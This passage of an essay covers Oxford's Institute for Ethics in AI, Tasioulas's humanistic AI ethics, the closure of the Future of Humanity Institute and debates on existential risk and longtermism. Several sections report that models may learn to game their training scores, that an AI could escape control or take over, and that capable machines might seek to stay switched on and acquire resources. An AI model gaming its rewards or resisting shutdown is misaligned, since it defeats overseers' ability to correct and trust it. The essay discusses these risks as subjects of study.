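For AI, this means that existing law may require too little. Tasioulas criticised the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on AI for treating human rights law as a foundation, since that law leaves out environmental values, tends not to bind companies directly and is itself open to moral criticism. Campaigners may also claim too much. A Dutch research institute has proposed a human right to meaningful human contact, and Tasioulas leaves open whether the value of dealing with a human being is important enough to be a right.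 One difficulty with his approach is that people disagree about moral rights at least as much as about laws, and someone harmed by an AI system can usually enforce only their legal rights.

### Aristotle and the good life

If rights are only part of ethics, AI policy also needs an account of what makes a life go well. The Lyceum Project, which Tasioulas ran with Josiah Ober, a Stanford scholar of ancient Greek politics, took its account from Aristotle. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), Ober and Tasioulas reject the idea that a new technology requires a new ethics, and call Aristotle's basic approach "the most compelling framework" for dealing with AI. In *Why AI Needs Aristotle* (2024), a post on the Institute's website, they contrast his approach with those that aim at economic growth, satisfied preferences or compliance with the law.

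Aristotle's view of the good life suits Tasioulas. Aristotle thought that people live well by using their abilities, especially reason, together with others in a political community, which is close to what Tasioulas means by participation. Aristotle also defended slavery and excluded women from politics, so a modern version of his view has to discard much of it.

A more serious objection comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that governments should not base their decisions on ethical views that reasonable people disagree about. Tasioulas replied in 2022 that how to respect people who disagree is itself an ethical question, so nobody can avoid taking an ethical position. That seems right, but it does not show that people should take Aristotle's position.

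Tasioulas is developing humanistic ethics further with Hélène Landemore, the Yale philosopher who spoke at the Institute's launch and has written about how digital technology could open up democracy. According to the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that published his 2025 essay, their project is part of AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences.

### From the EU's AI Act to the United Nations

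In *The EU's AI Act at a Crossroads for Rights*, Tasioulas and Green (2023) applied the argument about rights to the European Union's AI Act, which governments were still negotiating. Apart from outright bans, the draft placed its strictest duties on AI systems in listed areas such as recruitment, policing and emergency medical help. Tasioulas and Green objected that nobody can list in advance all the places where AI might violate rights. Software that helped a family doctor prioritise routine appointments would escape the strict rules even if it discriminated against women, because the list covered medical help only in emergencies.

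They also opposed a plan by Germany, France and Italy to exempt foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build products such as ChatGPT. They wrote that fewer than twenty companies in the world could make such models, and that the firms that built on them had much less expertise to comply with the rules.

Tasioulas and Green expected the list to remain, so they proposed adding general ethical guidelines for every system. The final Act of 2024 kept the list but also placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models and referred to the guidelines in its preamble. Tasioulas and Green gave little weight to one advantage of a list, which is that a company can find out beforehand whether the strict rules apply to it.

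In February 2025, a summit in Paris ended with a declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign. In the title of a post that month on the Institute's *AI Ethics at Oxford Blog*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green called the summit "a missed opportunity for global AI governance". Tasioulas had argued since 2019 that some problems, such as autonomous weapons, need international rules.

Cofone wrote on the same blog that May about why AI harm escapes accountability. He focused on what happens after a system has harmed someone, which the AI Act's risk categories do not cover. A better list of risky systems would not help victims prove intangible harms, such as humiliation, in court.

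In the most recent international step, the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote on 6 October 2026. Shany describes it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* (2026) as the council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights. It affirms that international law applies to AI and calls on states to act against AI's harmful effects on human rights. It also supports human oversight, remedies for victims and human rights checks by companies. Shany welcomes the resolution but says it "falls short in several ways". The council's resolutions do not bind states, so the effect of this one will depend on what governments do with it.

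Shany and Tasioulas both take human rights seriously, but Tasioulas is more wary of turning values into legal rights. Shany, an international lawyer, wants an international AI bill of human rights and has written of an "emerging right to a human decision maker". The resolution covers cultural diversity and the digital divide as well as privacy and free expression, and Tasioulas would probably ask which of these are rights and which are important goals of another kind.

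The Institute has also given fellowships to two of the people its former director, Tasioulas, disagrees with most. One is Russell, his main example of a preference utilitarian. The other is Sunstein, who argues that algorithms can rid official decisions of "noise", meaning unwanted variation between judges or from one day to the next. Tasioulas replies that some of this variation is harmless, because different decisions can be equally reasonable.

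### Harcourt's question about humanity

Harcourt's own research theme, shared with two younger colleagues, begins with the word "intelligence". The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI and humanity* questions whether human intelligence can exist apart from other features of human life, such as mortality and dependence on one another. It also raises the question of whether a machine can apologise, commiserate or even tell somebody something.

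This continues Tasioulas's discussion of inherent significance, where he also argued that a shared human nature helps people understand each other. But Tasioulas usually moves from a value to an institution, such as a court, a workplace or a parliament, while Harcourt examines ordinary exchanges between people and what they presuppose. Harcourt's questions are less immediately useful to a legislator. The Institute still addresses legal questions, and it held its first summit on AI and human rights the day before the UN resolution.

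Both approaches bear on the burglar's case. Harcourt's theme suggests that telling someone something may be partly a relationship between people, like shaking hands, and not just a way of passing on information. If so, a program could print accurate reasons for the burglar's eighteen-month sentence and still not have told him why he was going to prison.

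## How does the Institute relate to Oxford's research on existential risk?

When Tasioulas arrived, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy already had an institute well known for its interest in AI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), founded in 2005. The two institutes' work overlapped less than one might expect. FHI's researchers mostly studied whether humanity would survive powerful new technologies, while Tasioulas and his colleagues mostly ask how people can live well and govern themselves in a world with AI.

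### FHI's nineteen years

The Future of Humanity Institute owed its start to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, used a small part of the money to hire three researchers. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom wanted clever people who could work without an established method, and he tried to spare them teaching and other ordinary academic duties.

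One of the three was Anders Sandberg, who later wrote FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). It is the fullest account of the research, though Sandberg admits that it is not unbiased. The group began with the ethics of human enhancement, such as using technology to improve memory or concentration, and gradually turned to existential risk.

In a 2019 paper, three FHI researchers and associates used fossil evidence to put an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years. If the natural risk were 1% a century, the chance of lasting that long would be around two in a billion, so the true risk is probably far lower. They concluded that the dangers people create for themselves are greater. However, a long record of survival may make the world seem safer than it is,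 because people can only look back on a past that humanity survived. FHI had studied this problem for years.

AI became central to FHI's work almost by accident. Bostrom started a book on existential risks in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the danger that AI systems much more capable than people might escape human control. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers, and in 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up an AI governance team, which grew to be FHI's largest team.

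### The freeze and the closure

FHI did not close for lack of money. In 2018 the American foundation Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million as part of what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. According to Sandberg, much of this went unspent because the faculty had too little administrative capacity for hiring and then stopped FHI from hiring at all. The faculty imposed the hiring freeze in 2020, along with a freeze on fundraising. FHI had about forty staff at its peak before the pandemic, but by June 2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 size. Dafoe's team had left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

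Former staff mostly blame the faculty. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and a joke unit of effort, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

Ough also found fault on FHI's side. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter telling Bostrom that he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Some of the quarrels were petty, such as one over a SIM card that FHI bought for a visitor and forgot to cancel, which left the faculty to pay the bills. FHI conceded part of the point in its final report, which Cherwell's *Institute accused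 of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* quoted: "We did not invest enough in university politics and sociality".

The university has said little about why it closed FHI. It told Cherwell that the closure was a "difficult decision", and told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". Bostrom says the reason it gave him was that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. He also asked about a 1996 email, which resurfaced in January 2023, in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university said the email had not influenced the decision. It had suspended him while it investigated the email, then concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

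The freeze began in the year the Institute made its first appointments, in the same faculty, but the timing seems to be a coincidence. The grievances that FHI's staff described to Ough concern grants, contracts and rules, and he does not mention the Institute. Several staff said that relations worsened in 2018 under a new chair of the faculty. Harcourt, now the Institute's director, was the previous chair, so that complaint is about the years after he stepped down.

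### Where the research went

In November 2024 Ough pointed out that a comparable institute, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), had survived in the faculty. GPI opened in 2018 and brought philosophers, economists and psychologists together to study how to do the most good. Its researchers published on existential risk, the ethics of the far future and the possible consciousness of AI systems, in a more conventional academic style than FHI's. But GPI closed too, at the end of July 2025.

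The main centre still inside the university is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which aims to "anticipate and mitigate lasting risks from AI". It belongs to the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin also founded and which paid for most of FHI's first decade. Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations, runs the initiative with Michael Osborne, who works on machine learning. The initiative's staff list includes three people from FHI: Toby Ord, Ben Garfinkel and, as a visiting fellow, Dafoe. Trager also leads GovAI's work on international governance.

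This group is closer to government than FHI was for most of its history. Its recent publications include a plan for several countries to develop advanced AI together and a proposal for taxes to reduce the economic risks of AI. In 2026 Oxford Martin School researchers told members of Parliament that Britain could not count on access to the most advanced systems.

Forethought has taken up more of FHI's speculative work, but it is a non-profit company with private donors, outside the university. Its researchers study the transition to superintelligent AI, including what rights to give digital minds. They think a century of technological progress could happen in a few years once AI can replace human researchers. William MacAskill, who co-founded GPI and was previously an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford, works at Forethought. With FHI and GPI gone, the Faculty of Philosophy no longer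 has a centre devoted to these questions.

### Tasioulas on superintelligence

Tasioulas has never made existential risk one of the Institute's main subjects. In the Blog of the APA's *Interview with John Tasioulas* (2022), he said that a field full of hype and fear-mongering should avoid "philosophical speculations that escape the orbit of the feasible". In his 2022 essay on humanistic ethics, he explained why he had written mainly about narrow AI, meaning systems that perform limited tasks such as recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or surpass people across most intellectual work, but Tasioulas thought it seriously doubtful that it would emerge "within any realistically foreseeable time frame". He also thought that discussions of AGI relied on a poor idea of intelligence, and that focusing on it often "distracts us from the more immediate questions of narrow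 AI".

He wrote this months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and his doubt about timing looks much weaker now. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the scoring. At the same event Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Forbes Australia reported both warnings in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

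Neither man was answering Tasioulas, and the three-year figure is only Christiano's judgement. But their warnings undercut the idea that takeover is too remote for serious ethics, because both men helped to build the technology and Christiano's fear is based on how companies train models now.

The disagreement about intelligence is harder to settle. Tasioulas objects to Russell's "impoverished conception of intelligence" as well as to his ethics. Russell treats intelligence as skill in achieving goals, whatever they are. Tasioulas complains that a machine that wiped out humanity to make more paper clips could count as superintelligent on that definition. He thinks that real intelligence includes choosing sensible ends.

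Bostrom had already argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence, in the sense of skill at prediction and planning, could go with almost any final goal, however strange. He added that machines with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Tasioulas may be right that the paper-clip machine does not deserve the word "intelligent", but people would still have to stop it from killing them, so his point does little to reduce the danger.

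Russell takes loss of control very seriously. He gave the keynote at a conference that FHI hosted in Oxford in 2013, and he is now one of the Institute's senior fellows. In *Human Compatible*, he proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let someone switch it off, because the attempt is evidence that it is doing something wrong. Tasioulas objects to treating preferences as the measure of value, but much of Russell's proposal doesn't depend on that. A machine could be just as uncertain, and just as willing to accept correction, if its designers had a richer idea of the good than satisfied preferences.

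### Is existential risk a distraction?

In worrying about distraction, Tasioulas assumes that research on AGI competes for attention with research on present-day harms. Some FHI staff thought the two were harder to separate. In January 2020, before the Institute had its first academic team, Dafoe and Carina Prunkl of FHI spoke at an Ethics in AI seminar in Oxford. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, *AI Governance*, had listed risks of advanced AI including inequality, stronger totalitarian governments and a race in which developers sacrifice safety, and Tasioulas could agree with most of that list.

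In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate how advanced an AI system is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. For example, present-day AI might have effects that last for centuries, and an extreme harm might happen soon. On this view, existential risk is one legitimate concern among others, and researchers should say which of these features makes a problem important to them.

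Prunkl moved to the Institute later that year. In 2021 she published a paper with Dafoe and others on an AI conference that required researchers to describe the wider effects of their work. It still appears among the Future of Humanity Institute's key papers. Tasioulas thanked her for comments on his 2022 essay and, in the Blog of the APA, named her among the young people who made him hopeful about the field.

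He is also less dismissive of catastrophe than the talk of distraction suggests. The same interview mentions AI's challenges alongside "the other existential challenges confronting humanity, such as climate change and nuclear proliferation". In Oxford University's *Embedding philosophy in the ethics of AI*, he hoped liberal democracies could agree with countries such as China on minimal global safeguards "to prevent the worst kind of horrors emerging". Those horrors probably include AI weapons, which worried him more than a far-off future did.

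His deeper disagreement is about who should decide. Effective altruism, a movement which Ord at FHI helped found, tries to measure and maximise the good that people's efforts do. Tasioulas wrote in a note that it was arguably an expression of a "depoliticized and, in its effect, ultimately conservative view of ethics", because it concentrates on what individuals should do and neglects institutions. That criticism is unfair to FHI, whose staff advised the United Nations and gave evidence to the British Parliament. But advising officials is still a way of influencing elites, and Tasioulas told Oxford University that "social justice doesn't tend to come from elites". He wants an informed public to make the important choices about AI. Someone who accepts Christiano's three years may reply that there is too little time to educate the public, though urgency is also a common excuse for excluding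 them.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, have tried to join these concerns in *AI’s existential crisis*. They argue that when AI companies warn of existential risks from their own products, the public that funds them should demand more than promises of economic growth. According to a summary from the Oxford Martin School, Osborne and his colleague Fazl Barez think nobody can yet tell whether AI is slipping out of control, because the tools for measuring this are too poor. They think better tools would help to rein in both AI and the companies that own it.

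### What do we owe people in the far future?

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Bostrom gave an early argument for part of this view in 2003. He argued that if humanity survives, vastly more people may live in the future than are alive today, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could be worth more than almost anything else we could do. Tasioulas has made a general criticism of the habit of adding up benefits, but two philosophers with links to the Institute have examined Bostrom's argument much more closely.

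David Thorstad, who visited the Institute in 2026, used to work at GPI. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he showed that the argument for a huge payoff sits badly with the belief that humanity is in great danger. Suppose that each century of human life has the value v, and that each century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

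With a risk of 20% a century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, which raises our chance of surviving it by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, counting this century and all later ones, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r has dropped out because a more dangerous world gives us more risk to remove but leaves a shorter future to protect, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even if we removed all of this century's risk, we would gain just one century's worth of value, which is a great deal but nowhere near astronomical.

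The usual reply is that we live in an unusually dangerous time. If the risk fell to one in a thousand from next century, surviving this one would be worth a thousand centuries, and removing the present 20% risk would gain two hundred. Thorstad thinks the arguments for expecting such a fall are weak. He is also sceptical about runaway AI. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argued that research tends to get harder as it advances and that a single bottleneck can slow all of it, which is roughly the opposite of what Forethought expects.

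Emma Curran raises a different problem in *Longtermism and Aggregation* (2025), which GPI had released earlier as a working paper. Many people doubt that a very large number of small benefits should outweigh a large benefit to one person. It seems wrong, for example, to let someone die to spare a billion people a mild headache. Curran argues that longtermist projects depend on adding up small benefits in this way. A project that slightly improves the odds for people in the far future gives each of them only a minute chance of benefiting, so each has a very weak claim on our help. A sick person whom we can probably cure today has a much stronger claim, and if we compare claims one person at a time, we should help the sick person, however many future people there may be.

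Curran's argument fits well with Tasioulas's objection that a crowd's enjoyment cannot justify feeding Christians to lions. Curran and Thorstad both criticize the reasoning that gives priority to the far future, but neither argument shows that extinction would be unimportant.

They also matter less if the danger is close. A takeover within three years would threaten people who are alive now, whose claims to protection are as strong as anyone's. Governments already weigh costs against benefits when deciding how much to spend on saving lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), another GPI publication, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that by this standard governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they ignore the far future. Someone could therefore reject longtermism, as Tasioulas's view of ethics suggests he would, and still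 think that AI takeover deserves a large share of the Institute's attention.

### Did the Institute replace FHI?

As soon as FHI closed, some of its admirers compared it with the Institute. In the comments on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, one reader saw some overlap between the two but could not think of a single idea from the Institute that had affected their thinking. The writer Gwern replied that GPI was the closest thing to FHI left in Oxford. LessWrong grew out of a blog that FHI had helped to start, so its readers were bound to know FHI's ideas better, but they were right about the difference in subject. The Institute has no counterpart to FHI's work on pandemics, alien civilisations or the physical limits of technology, and FHI had nothing like the Institute's work on courts and social care.

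The Institute and FHI also recruited differently. FHI employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, on temporary contracts, and judged ideas more by their possible importance than by where a journal might publish them. Tasioulas told the Blog of the APA that his colleagues did not depend on "soft money", or short-term grants. He said they had established posts, so other Oxford philosophers would accept them as peers and not as people engaged in "parallel play", as when small children play side by side but not together. He did not mention FHI, but its relations with the faculty show why this mattered, since FHI never quite belonged to the faculty in the way the Institute was designed to.

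Few people moved between FHI and the Institute. Prunkl was the only member of the Institute's first academic team known to have come from FHI, and she left FHI more than three years before it closed. By the end of 2024, Ord had gone to the Oxford Martin School, Sandberg had joined a new centre for studying long-term futures, and their colleague Stuart Armstrong had co-founded an AI safety company.

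Their money also came from different sources, although technology fortunes helped fund both. From 2005 to 2016, about 60% of FHI's funding came from the Martin School and the rest from the insurer Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy later became its largest supporter. The Institute began with a gift Schwarzman made in 2019, a year before the freeze and nearly five years before FHI closed. This timing makes it unlikely that Oxford created the Institute to replace FHI.
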